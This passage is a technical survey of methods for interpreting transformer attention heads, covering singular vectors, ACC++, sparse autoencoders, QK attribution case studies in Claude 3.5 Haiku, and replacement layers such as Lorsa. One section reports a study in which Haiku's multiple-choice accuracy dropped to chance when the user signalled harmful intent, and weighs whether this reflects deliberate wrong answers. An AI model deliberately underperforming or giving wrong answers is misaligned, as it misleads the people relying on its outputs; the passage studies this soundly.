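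This concentration depends on the particular directions of the matrix's singular vectors, not just on its low rank. In a control that randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the concentration no longer emerged over training.

They also report that one to four terms were typically enough to reconstruct the relative score in the trained model. This count can understate how many terms are large, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total. If three terms contribute 6, 5 and −5, the total is 6 and the count is one, even though the other two terms are nearly as large in magnitude. Their main measure of sparsity avoids this problem by comparing the square of the terms' average size with the average of their squares. By that measure, these three terms are hardly concentrated at all.

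### When singular vectors match features

Singular vectors are orthogonal by construction, but features need not be, and a model with more features than dimensions cannot make them all orthogonal. If the features a head uses overlap, its singular vectors may be mixtures of them.

Suppose a head should respond to two pairs of features with equal strength. The query-side features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the key-side features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. Adding the two rank-1 matrices gives

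$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Its query-side singular vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each 45 degrees from both features, so the first represents the sum of the two features and the second their difference. When the first feature pair is present, the first term still supplies 0.8 of the total score of 1. We would expect a few terms to dominate if singular vectors matched features, but this example shows that a term can also dominate when they don't.

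The singular vectors match the features more closely when the pairs differ in strength. If the first pair is three times as strong as the second, the top singular vectors are 12 degrees from the first pair's query-side feature and 3 degrees from its key-side feature. But the second key-side singular vector is still 40 degrees from the second pair's key-side feature.

Franco and colleagues used a toy model, whose features they could observe directly, to study when to expect a match. Each token was a sum of vectors chosen at random from 20 feature vectors in 10 dimensions. The model learned the feature vectors and the head's weights together. It had to recover the strength of every feature from the token's vector, and the head had to attend when the query token had one chosen feature and the key token had another.

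Without the head, the features settled into ten pairs of opposites. With the head, the two chosen features became orthogonal to all the others and matched the head's top pair of singular vectors. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs for the head to detect, all 20 pairs matched pairs of singular vectors. Training can therefore remove the overlap that causes mixtures, because it changes the features as well as the weights. But the toy model has only one head. In a real model, hundreds of heads read the same residual stream, and one arrangement of features may not suit them all.

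The match failed in some settings:

- When each feature occurred in only 2% of tokens, just one of four pairs matched its expected singular vectors. The pairs were probably too rare for the head to learn.
- When a head had more feature pairs to detect than dimensions, the strongest pairs kept their own singular vectors, but the weakest shared the last one. The head could not tell these apart and could match the query feature of one pair with the key feature of another.

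They also proved what an ideally trained head does when the features are fixed and it has one pair to detect. The QK matrix has rank 1, and its query-side singular vector is

$$u \;\propto\; C^{-1} f_1, \qquad C = \sum_i f_i f_i^\top$$

where $f_1$ is the query feature to detect and the sum runs over all features on the query side. The key side works in the same way. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, *C* only rescales vectors and the singular vector points exactly along the feature.

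When the features are not orthogonal, the singular vector is a detector for the feature, not the feature itself. For example, with two query-side features, $f_1$ = (1, 0) and $f_2$ = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives *u* = (0.8, −0.6). This vector is orthogonal to $f_2$, so the head ignores $f_2$ as it should, but it is 37 degrees from $f_1$.

A further theorem limits the error when the spread is nearly even. If the spread on both sides is within 5% of perfectly even in every direction, the singular vectors are within about 15 degrees of the features. At 10%, they are only guaranteed to be within about 52 degrees. This is a worst-case bound, but it requires the features to be spread very evenly, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that activations in real models favour certain directions. Some singular vectors may match those common directions instead of features.

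### Tracing what caused the attention

Even if a singular vector is not a feature, it can help show which earlier components made a head attend to a token. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC++ for this. ACC stands for attention-causal communication, the name of an earlier version. For one head and one pair of tokens, it works as follows:

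1. Write the residual stream vector at the query position as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs.
2. Project each output onto each query-side singular vector. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input.
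4. Remove the candidates one at a time, starting with the most important, and recalculate the weight until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.

The method repeats these steps for the key side, using the key-side singular vectors. It then moves to the heads that wrote the signals to find why they attended where they did. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has more than 7,000 query-side candidates, of which the method chooses a few.

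The earlier version of ACC++ chose components and directions separately and replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. ACC++ recalculates the actual softmax, so it can ignore a signal that raises all scores equally. On a task in which GPT-2 small chooses a gendered pronoun, ACC++ kept 27 components on average, compared with 114 for the earlier version. Most signals used a single singular direction.

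To see whether the signals mean anything, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the token pairs where it was strongest. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to distinguish such pairs from random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. All the signals came from prompts for the indirect-object task. This is a weak test, because a description only has to work better on strong examples than on random ones.

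ACC++ runs the model only once per prompt, because it removes signals within the head's formula. It therefore establishes what caused the attention weight, but not whether that weight affected the answer. It also doesn't explain why an MLP wrote a signal, and the number of signals depends on a threshold set by a rule of thumb.

Rotary position encoding gives a head a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens, so each distance would need its own SVD. ACC++ keeps one matrix and moves the rotation into the token vectors. The scores remain exact, but the singular vectors then describe position-adjusted vectors rather than the residual stream.

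### Learning which directions a task needs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, selected directions by their effect on the model's output. They applied SVD to the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, and to the MLP matrices, with the biases included. Each singular direction got an adjustable factor $m_k$ between 0 and 1, called a mask. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the masks, minimising

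$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_M) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

where *p* is the original model's distribution over next tokens and $p_M$ is the masked model's. The first term preserves the model's behaviour, and the second pushes masks towards 0. In the OV and MLP matrices, what a mask removes is replaced by the corresponding signal from a slightly altered prompt, which keeps the inputs to later layers close to normal.

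| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gendered pronoun | 97% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Greater number | 95% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |

For pronouns, keeping a small share of the directions nearly preserves the model's accuracy. On the greater-number task, the exact-match rate after pruning is 0.33, which hardly supports Ahmad and colleagues' description of the effect as minimal there also. The learned selection still preserved the output much better than choosing the directions with the largest singular values or choosing at random. This agrees with the Pythia results, where directions with small singular values often mattered most.

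They then examined head 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9), one of the heads known to copy the correct name in the indirect-object task. Several directions with high masks responded to different things. The seventh direction separated names from action words, with average projections of 3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th responded to names, often more strongly at the first mention. The first responded almost exclusively to the first token of the text.

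The directions clearly differ, but the evidence doesn't establish that they perform separate functions. The seventh and 28th directions both respond to names, and the examples come from the task's templates, which contain few kinds of words. The first direction may simply reflect the attention sink, since the first token has an unusual vector in many models. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally justified their assumption that singular directions are meaningful and causal.

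They also found directions that raise the logits of "he" or "she" by an amount that varies with the context. Changing the strength of these directions flipped the model's choice of pronoun every time. A large enough increase in the logit of "she" would flip the choice even if the model didn't normally use the direction, so the natural variation with context is better evidence that the model uses it.

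### What the weights leave out

The weights determine how a head would respond to any vector, including vectors that never occur. For example, a QK matrix could pair a query direction found only in French poetry with a key direction found only in computer code. Even if the pair had a large singular value, it would hardly affect the model's behaviour, because French poetry and code seldom appear in the same text.

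The distribution of inputs also affects what a singular vector means. In the example with two overlapping features, multiplying *u* = (0.8, −0.6) by *C* gives (0.8, 0), which points exactly along the feature. But *C* depends on all the features in the token vectors and isn't contained in the head's weights, so one would have to estimate it from the model's activations on real text.

SVD is therefore best used to produce a short list of candidate directions to check against activations, as ACC++ does for each prompt. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead use data to find the directions themselves, comparing covariances to identify small subspaces in which query and key features align. In large language models, they found subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, which links items that belong together,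 and they could attribute attention scores to these features.

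## Explaining a score by pairs of features

Lee and colleagues find features within the space of a head's queries and keys. More commonly, researchers build one dictionary of features for the residual stream and apply it to every head that reads the stream. An attention score can then be written as a list of feature pairs, each with a number for how much it adds to the score. One pair might be "first name" at the query position and "title before a name" at the key position.

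### Sparse autoencoders

A model can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions, because only a few are present at any one position, but orthogonal directions such as singular vectors then cannot separate them all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find them anyway. It computes an activation for each of thousands or millions of features and rebuilds the original vector from the few that are active:

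$$x = \sum_m f_m(x)\,d_m + b + \varepsilon(x), \qquad f_m(x) = \text{ReLU}(x \cdot e_m + c_m)$$

Here $d_m$ is the direction of feature *m*, and $f_m(x)$ is its activation, which is never negative. The learned vector $e_m$ and learned number $c_m$ determine when the feature is active, and *b* is a constant vector. The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is what the features and the constant do not reproduce.

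Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained their SAEs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_m f_m(x)$$

The first part keeps the error small and the second pushes most activations to zero. A larger λ therefore gives fewer active features and a larger error. Training produces only directions, so a person or a language model has to label each feature afterwards, usually by reading the texts in which it is most active.

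### Multiplying out the score

An attention score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the query-side vector when the key-side vector is fixed, and the other way round. One can therefore replace both vectors with their feature sums and multiply out. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call the result QK attribution. If $\hat{x}$ is the part of a vector that the features supply and $r = b + \varepsilon$ is the rest, the score is

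$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Bigl[\sum_p \sum_q f_p(x_i)\,f_q(x_j)\,\bigl(d_p W_{QK} d_q^\top\bigr) + \hat{x}_i W_{QK} r_j^\top + r_i W_{QK} \hat{x}_j^\top + r_i W_{QK} r_j^\top\Bigr]$$

The double sum has a term for every pair of active features, the last three terms contain the constants and errors, and together they equal the score exactly. The number $d_p W_{QK} d_q^\top$ depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary, so it is the same in every text, while the activations vary. With 50 active features at each position, a single score has 2,500 feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and examine the largest.

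One of their examples is a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". The table below uses invented numbers to show how two features on each side could make a head attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue". Activations are in brackets, and the last factor in each product is the fixed strength of the pair.

| Query feature | Key feature: follows "Mary" (3) | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle (2) |
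|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 |

The four products add up to 4.8. If the constants and errors add another 0.2, the score is 5, ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Two separate matches increase the head's attention to "Sue", and their effects on the weight multiply because the softmax exponentiates scores. Compared with a token that has neither match, the first pair multiplies the weight by about 20 and the second by another 4.5.

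Kamath and colleagues found this arrangement in Haiku, with two strong pairs and only weak cross terms. A rank-1 QK matrix could not produce such a table, since its rows would be multiples of each other. They also found many smaller contributions. One of these, from the query-side constant and general name features, suggests that these heads attend more to names whatever the current token is.

Ge and colleagues had already used the same expansion on GPT-2 small, with separate SAEs for the embeddings and for the output of every attention layer and MLP. In a text that contains "WebM" twice, the induction head 5.1 attended from the second "Web" to the first "M". The largest contributions to this attention score came from a "Web" feature at the query position combined with a feature for "the previous token is 'Web'" at the key position. The key-side feature came mainly from head 2.2, which appears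 to be a previous-token head. This is the two-step mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described in a two-layer model without MLPs.

A constant can matter more to a score than any pair of features. For example, a head in layer 1 of GPT-2 small attends to square brackets regardless of the current token. Ge and colleagues traced this mainly to a constant in the head that interacts with the bracket features.

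### How much each head carries

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if the head matters for the output. Kamath and colleagues use attribution graphs to help select heads. An attribution graph is a diagram of a model's computation on one prompt, in which the nodes are features and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to a later one. Earlier graphs kept the attention patterns fixed and added up the effects of all heads, so an edge could show that information moved from one token to another, but not which heads moved it or why they attended there.

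For a feature *s* at position *j* and a feature *t* at position *i* one layer later, the contribution of head *h* to the edge is its head loading:

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\,\bigl(v_s W_{OV}^h v_t^\top\bigr)\,\alpha_{ij}^h$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions. Suppose the activations are 4 and 2. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV term of 0.05 has a loading of 0.36. Another head with a weight of only 0.3 but an OV term of 0.5 has a loading of 1.2, so it carries more than three times as much.

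The formula only works for features in adjacent layers. Over a longer distance, information can pass through several heads. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 ways through each layer, including the direct path along the residual stream. Six layers give 13⁶ paths, or about 4.8 million, before counting MLPs or the different positions the information could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid having so many paths by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses one attention layer, and its attention part is a sum with one term per head.

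Two other methods that have been tried, SAEs on the attention outputs and trained replacements for the attention layers, both solve the problem of paths, but their errors build up in the residual stream from layer to layer until they dominate the graph. Using SAEs at every layer instead makes the edges through MLPs nonlinear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt it was computed on.

### Aunt Sally

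The first case is a simpler version of the one above. In a text about visits to "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The old attribution graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", which explains little about why the model predicted that token.

QK attribution showed that the heads carrying this edge combine a general preference for names with a more specific preference for names of aunts and uncles. For the second preference to apply, the token "Sally" must carry the information that it is an aunt's name. Other heads supply this information by attending from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it. They do so mostly because a "first name" feature at the query position interacts with a "title preceding name" feature at the key position. Kamath and colleagues did not examine position, which probably also matters, since a text may contain several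 names with titles.

They tested the account by steering, which means changing the strength of a feature while the model runs. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where selected heads compute their attention scores, so the values those heads copied stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

This required steering 3% to 10% of all heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads compensate for the steered ones (the hydra effect). When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. This is good evidence for compensation, though they did not study it in detail. The 3% to 10% is therefore not an estimate of how many heads normally produce the behaviour.

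A similar experiment with antonyms gave a more specific result. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (big). When Kamath and colleagues weakened "opposite" features on the query side, the model's predictions shifted towards "petit" and words of similar meaning, such as "faible" (weak). General damage to the model would be unlikely to make it give synonyms instead of antonyms.

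### The correct answer to a multiple-choice question

In the second case, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, choosing B, 1945, over 1776 and 1865. In the heads that carry the letter B forward, the main interaction is between a key feature for "correct answer" and a query feature that Luger and colleagues describe as representing being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query-side constant also interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so these heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context.

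Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of answer B, and in some tests also added it to the tokens of A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's choice supported their account. They could not fully explain how the model computes the feature, because SAE errors obscured the relevant inputs that came from other tokens.

A follow-up in *Circuits Updates* (2025), which Anthropic presents as preliminary, used 129 two-option questions instead of a single prompt. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a preceding statement suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm.

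The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option for about 93% of the questions. But in the heads that select the answer, a refusal feature at the query position interacted with harm-detection features at the key positions and lowered the scores. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. Weakening the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when Anthropic did so only on the query side of some middle-layer heads.

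With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would give. This is more consistent with heads that can no longer tell the answers apart than with a model that deliberately picks the wrong one. The key side of the explanation is also less well supported. Weakening a harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably restore accuracy, although adding it to the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%.

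The LessWrong post *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* raises a more basic objection. If the question comes after the options, the causal mask prevents the option tokens from containing any information about which option is correct. Yet Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct answered 91.8% of easy science questions correctly in that order, compared with 98.6% with the question first. In this model, and in two smaller models on other tasks, nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects on the answer in both orders.

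The objection rules out a "correct answer" feature on the options as the only mechanism. Haiku may still use the feature when the question comes first, as the steering experiments suggest. The same heads could also respond to different feature pairs in the two orders, a possibility acknowledged in the post. QK attributions for both orders could settle this, but a list of important heads cannot.

### The colour of a banana

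In the third case, Haiku has to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", or "No" when "red" replaces "yellow" in the prompt. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

Instead, two groups of heads attend from the colour word to "banana". Kamath and colleagues call them concordance heads, which attend more when the colour fits, and discordance heads, which attend more when it doesn't. The comparison takes place in the attention scores. "Yellow" and "banana" features together raise them for the concordance heads and lower them for the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" features do the opposite. When they attend to "banana", the concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties and the discordance heads write one for discordant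 statements.

On the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single such head also reversed an answer.

Steering had to be stronger to change "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads than to change "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. One explanation, which Kamath and colleagues offer but have not tested, is that different concordance heads check different aspects of a statement, and all of these must match for a "Yes", whereas one clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

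The same heads also distinguish correct from incorrect sums. Haiku accepts 18 + 5 = 23 and rejects 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", a feature for numbers at intervals of 5 raises the concordance heads' scores for "5" and lowers them for "6". Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computed the sum.

The eigenvalues of the QK matrices provide some support that does not depend on the SAE. They tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads, as expected if concordance heads respond to matches and discordance heads to mismatches.

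### Features of the attention output

QK attribution starts from the vectors that a head reads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) instead trains an SAE on what the heads produce. It concatenates the results $r_i^h$ of all heads in a layer, before the output matrix is applied, and decomposes the resulting vector into features.

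Joining the heads lets the SAE find features to which several heads contribute. This matters if attention superposition occurs, where one attention behaviour is distributed over several heads. Each feature's direction also has one block per head, and the length of each block indicates how much of the feature that head writes.

The same split works for the activation on a given text. If $e_m^h$ is the block of the vector $e_m$ that belongs to head *h*, then before the constant and the ReLU, the activation of feature *m* at position *i* is

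$$\sum_h r_i^h \cdot e_m^h = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\,\bigl(x_j W_V^h\bigr) \cdot e_m^h$$

Each term is the contribution of one source position through one head, with the attention weights held fixed. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution.

The researchers judged each SAE by how few features were active at a time, how well the model worked with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original output, and how many of 30 randomly chosen features per layer they could interpret. The second measure, loss recovery, is 100% if the reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged and 0% if the loss is as high as when the output is replaced with zero.

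| Model and layer | Active features | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 12 layers | 3–21 | 76%–99% | 80% on average |
| GELU-2L (two layers), layer 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The loss figures would look worse with mean ablation as the baseline. Gemma-2B, the largest of the three models, has the worst values in every column, but the test covered only one of its layers.

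Hundreds of the features each represent induction for a particular token. One is active when "board" should come next because it followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 cases that matched this pattern without activating the feature. They checked each case and judged that "board" was the wrong prediction, often because the text gave a stronger reason to repeat another token.

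To find out what each head of GPT-2 small does, they examined the ten features with the largest shares in it. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. They concluded that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that each performs several unrelated tasks. This figure depends on their judgement of which features are related, and on an SAE that may split one task into several features. They checked the result for head 10.2 without using the SAE. Removing this head harmed both digit copying and web address completion more than removing any other head in its layer did.

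The features also showed that two induction heads in layer 5 that look redundant behave differently. Head 5.5 attends to the right token even if only one preceding token matches, while head 5.1 generally needs at least two. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's induction score rose from less than 0.3 to over 0.7 when the match became longer. On natural text, replacing the token two positions back lowered head 5.1's score from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

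Kissane and colleagues also applied attention-output SAEs to the indirect-object task. These SAEs show what a layer wrote and which tokens that information came from, but they don't explain the attention weights.

### Turning pairs into rules

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, combined input and output features to obtain rules that apply to any text. They trained a separate SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and used an existing SAE for the inputs. For an output feature with encoder vector *e*, they calculated two numbers from the weights:

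$$\text{attention score}(q,k) = d_q W_{QK} d_k^\top, \qquad \text{value score}(k) = d_k W_V \cdot e$$

If both are positive, the result is a skip-gram rule, meaning that the output feature should be active if input feature *k* occurs somewhere before input feature *q*. For example, one feature in the first layer responds to "If" followed later by "then".

With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 best query features for each, then ranked these 10,000 pairs. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most output features well. Features in later layers needed more rules and were harder to predict.

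The test was fairly easy because the rules had to distinguish the texts in which a feature was most active from random texts in which it was inactive. Random texts rarely resemble the active ones, so they seldom reveal that a rule is too broad. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Absence rules describe what prevents a feature from being active. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but less strongly if "twitter" also appears. With "com" as the query, "://" has an attention score of 0.079 and a value score of 0.119, while "twitter" has scores of 0.097 and −0.007. To see how these numbers produce the rule, suppose every input feature has an activation of 5, three other tokens have scores of 0, and no scaling applies.

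| Text | Weight on "://" | Weight on "twitter" | Activation of the output feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "twitter" | 0.71 | none | 0.42 |
| With "twitter" | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Almost the entire drop comes from attention that "twitter" draws away from "://". Its slightly negative value score hardly matters.

Friedman and colleagues found such a distractor for most skip-gram features, and it occurred in 5% to 25% of the examples that matched the skip-gram. Each added copy of the distracting token lowered the activation further, up to the four copies they tried. A reader who looks only at texts where a feature is active could easily miss these rules.

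They also found a few counting rules, where the activation depends on how often something appears. One feature tends to be stronger when "games" occurs several times. Their method for choosing rules assumes that the same input feature attracts the attention and supplies the value. This assumption fails for a head that attends to the previous token because of its position but copies its meaning.

### Competition, errors and single prompts

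The "twitter" example also shows a weakness of QK attribution. The score from "com" to "://" and its list of feature pairs are the same in both texts, but the attention weight falls by half. Explaining the weight requires a comparison with the other key positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for all of them, but have no automatic way to pick out the important competitors. Luger and colleagues note that a head could attend to A when it is present and to B otherwise, just by giving A a higher score, and that studying one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal this.

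As with singular vectors, the pair with the largest contribution may add the same amount to every score and so have no effect on the attention weights. Subtracting each pair's average contribution at the other positions would remove such cases.

SAE errors at both the query and key positions affect the score. Suppose the features reproduce 80% of the vector at each position, in the right direction. The feature pairs then account for only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the score, and the rest is unexplained. The unexplained share can be larger for a particular head, because an SAE is trained to reproduce the whole vector, and its error may lie along a direction to which that head is especially sensitive. Both Anthropic studies report error terms that could not be interpreted.

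A list of pairs also describes only one prompt. In Ge and colleagues' example, the largest pairs for head 5.1 match a single preceding token, "Web". The word "in" before it was also repeated, and judging by Kissane and colleagues' results, the head would probably have attended far less if "in" had not been repeated. Similarly, Luger and colleagues found a head whose attributions were consistent with all years from 1000 to 1999, but which attended strongly only up to 1986.

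The strengths $d_p W_{QK} d_q^\top$ do not depend on the prompt, so one could tabulate them for a whole dictionary. Another LessWrong post, *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams*, attempts this for a middle layer of Gemma 2 with a dictionary of about 16,000 features. Such a table has more than 250 million entries per head. Like a list of singular vectors, it would need checking against activations from real text.

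## Training substitutes for attention layers and weights

A list of feature pairs explains why a head attends to a token, but it still describes each head separately. These descriptions will be confusing if one head has several unrelated functions or several heads share one. Researchers have therefore trained substitutes whose parts should be easier to interpret. Some methods replace a whole attention layer with a new one trained to reproduce its output, and others split the model's own weights into small pieces.

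### When a head is the wrong unit

Kissane and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is an unusually clear case, as it also links the halves of split words and the halves of years. When Luger and colleagues plotted its queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters in every plot. They found few examples outside these behaviours.

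A neuron, a single unit of an MLP, is more limited than a head because its output is one number times a fixed direction. If a polysemantic neuron responds equally to academic citations and to Korean text, later layers receive the same vector in both cases and need other neurons to tell the two apart. In this arrangement, called superposition, features share units and only a combination of units identifies a feature. A head with 64-dimensional values can write years along one direction and split words along another, so later layers can distinguish them from this head alone. Unlike a neuron, a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head is also in superposition.

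Other heads are hard to interpret because a single behaviour needs many dimensions. The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions in Haiku is also active in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers. In each case it seems to attend to and copy content that the model has marked as relevant. The features that mark relevance are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. When plotted, its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues guess that this head has only one behaviour, though they examined only a few examples and are not fully convinced. If they are right, splitting the head would break up a single behaviour.

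Attention superposition is the opposite problem, in which a behaviour is spread across several heads. Suppose two heads can each write only one number. The first attends to names and dates, and the second to names and prices.

| Present in the earlier text | First head writes | Second head writes |
|---|---|---|
| A name | 1 | 1 |
| A date | 1 | 0 |
| A price | 0 | 1 |
| A date and a price | 1 | 1 |

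Later layers can recognise names, dates and prices from only two heads, although neither head is specific to names. As the last row shows, a date together with a price looks the same as a name, so the arrangement works only if dates and prices seldom occur together.

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly of Anthropic constructed such a case in a toy model in 2024. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as having five attention behaviours in superposition over two heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that this also happens in real language models, but wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example. They also doubt that the toy models, including Anthropic's, capture something that occurs in real heads. A convincing example would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear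 only when several heads are examined together.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues designed Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) to undo attention superposition. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of heads, each of which has a one-dimensional value and writes along a single direction. Only the *K* heads with the largest outputs contribute at each position. With *h* now running over Lorsa heads, the output is

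$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^h\,(x_j \cdot w_V^h), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_O^h$$

Training minimises the squared difference between this output and that of the original layer, $\|\hat{y}_i - y_i\|^2$, averaged over a large sample of text. The original model stays fixed. $z_i^h$ measures how strongly Lorsa head $h$ acts at position $i$, and each term in its sum is the contribution of one earlier token.

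| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Ideally, each Lorsa head would have one-dimensional queries and keys too, but the imitation became much worse when He and colleagues gave them fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Giving each of thousands of heads its own full-size queries and keys would take too many parameters, so 64 Lorsa heads share one set of query and key weights in Pythia. If the residual stream has *d* dimensions, a shared set for 64-dimensional queries and keys has 2 × 64 × *d* weights, or 2*d* per head. The value and output directions add another 2*d*,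 for a total of 4*d* per head, the same as if each head had its own one-dimensional queries and keys.

Lorsa recovers many known types of head, usually in narrower versions. One Lorsa head in Pythia performs induction only for "you", and another only for last names. In Llama, several Lorsa heads respond to the numbers in simple sums. For "36 + 62 =", three heads retrieve information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits from 4 to 6, and one to final digits from 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three ranges.

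To measure interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each head from examples and then predict its activity from the description. They compared Lorsa with SAEs of the same size on Pythia's attention outputs. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa heads are therefore about as interpretable as SAE features, and they also have attention patterns.

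They also calculated how many original heads are needed to account for more than 90% of each Lorsa head. In Pythia, about half of the Lorsa heads needed one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. Elsewhere in the paper, the share of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads is only about 25%. Original heads that do the same job would also produce a spread, so this doesn't establish superposition. For example, the Lorsa head for "you" comes almost equally from original heads 5.0 and 5.7, each of which performs induction on its own.

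Lorsa also wastes much of its computation, because most of its heads are inactive. It cannot capture a behaviour that spans several layers, because each Lorsa module reproduces only one. Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that build on one another through queries or keys also failed in these models, although such composition is central to induction.

### Reusing the original attention patterns

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an earlier attempt at a wide replacement layer that learns its own attention patterns. Some of its heads implemented specific skip-trigrams or seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers attributed this to difficulties with training and switched to a simpler design, the multi-token transcoder, which keeps the original heads' attention patterns.

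A multi-token transcoder first computes feature activations at every position, as an SAE does. It then moves each feature's activations along that feature's own mixture of the original patterns, and finally writes along one direction per feature:

$$P^m = c_{m0}\,I + \sum_h c_{mh}\,A^h, \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_m \Bigl(\sum_j P^m_{ij}\, f_m(x_j)\Bigr) d_m$$

Here $A^h$ is the pattern of original head *h*, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves information where it is. Training determines the coefficients $c_{mh}$. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty on feature activations and a second penalty that prevents features from becoming permanently inactive.

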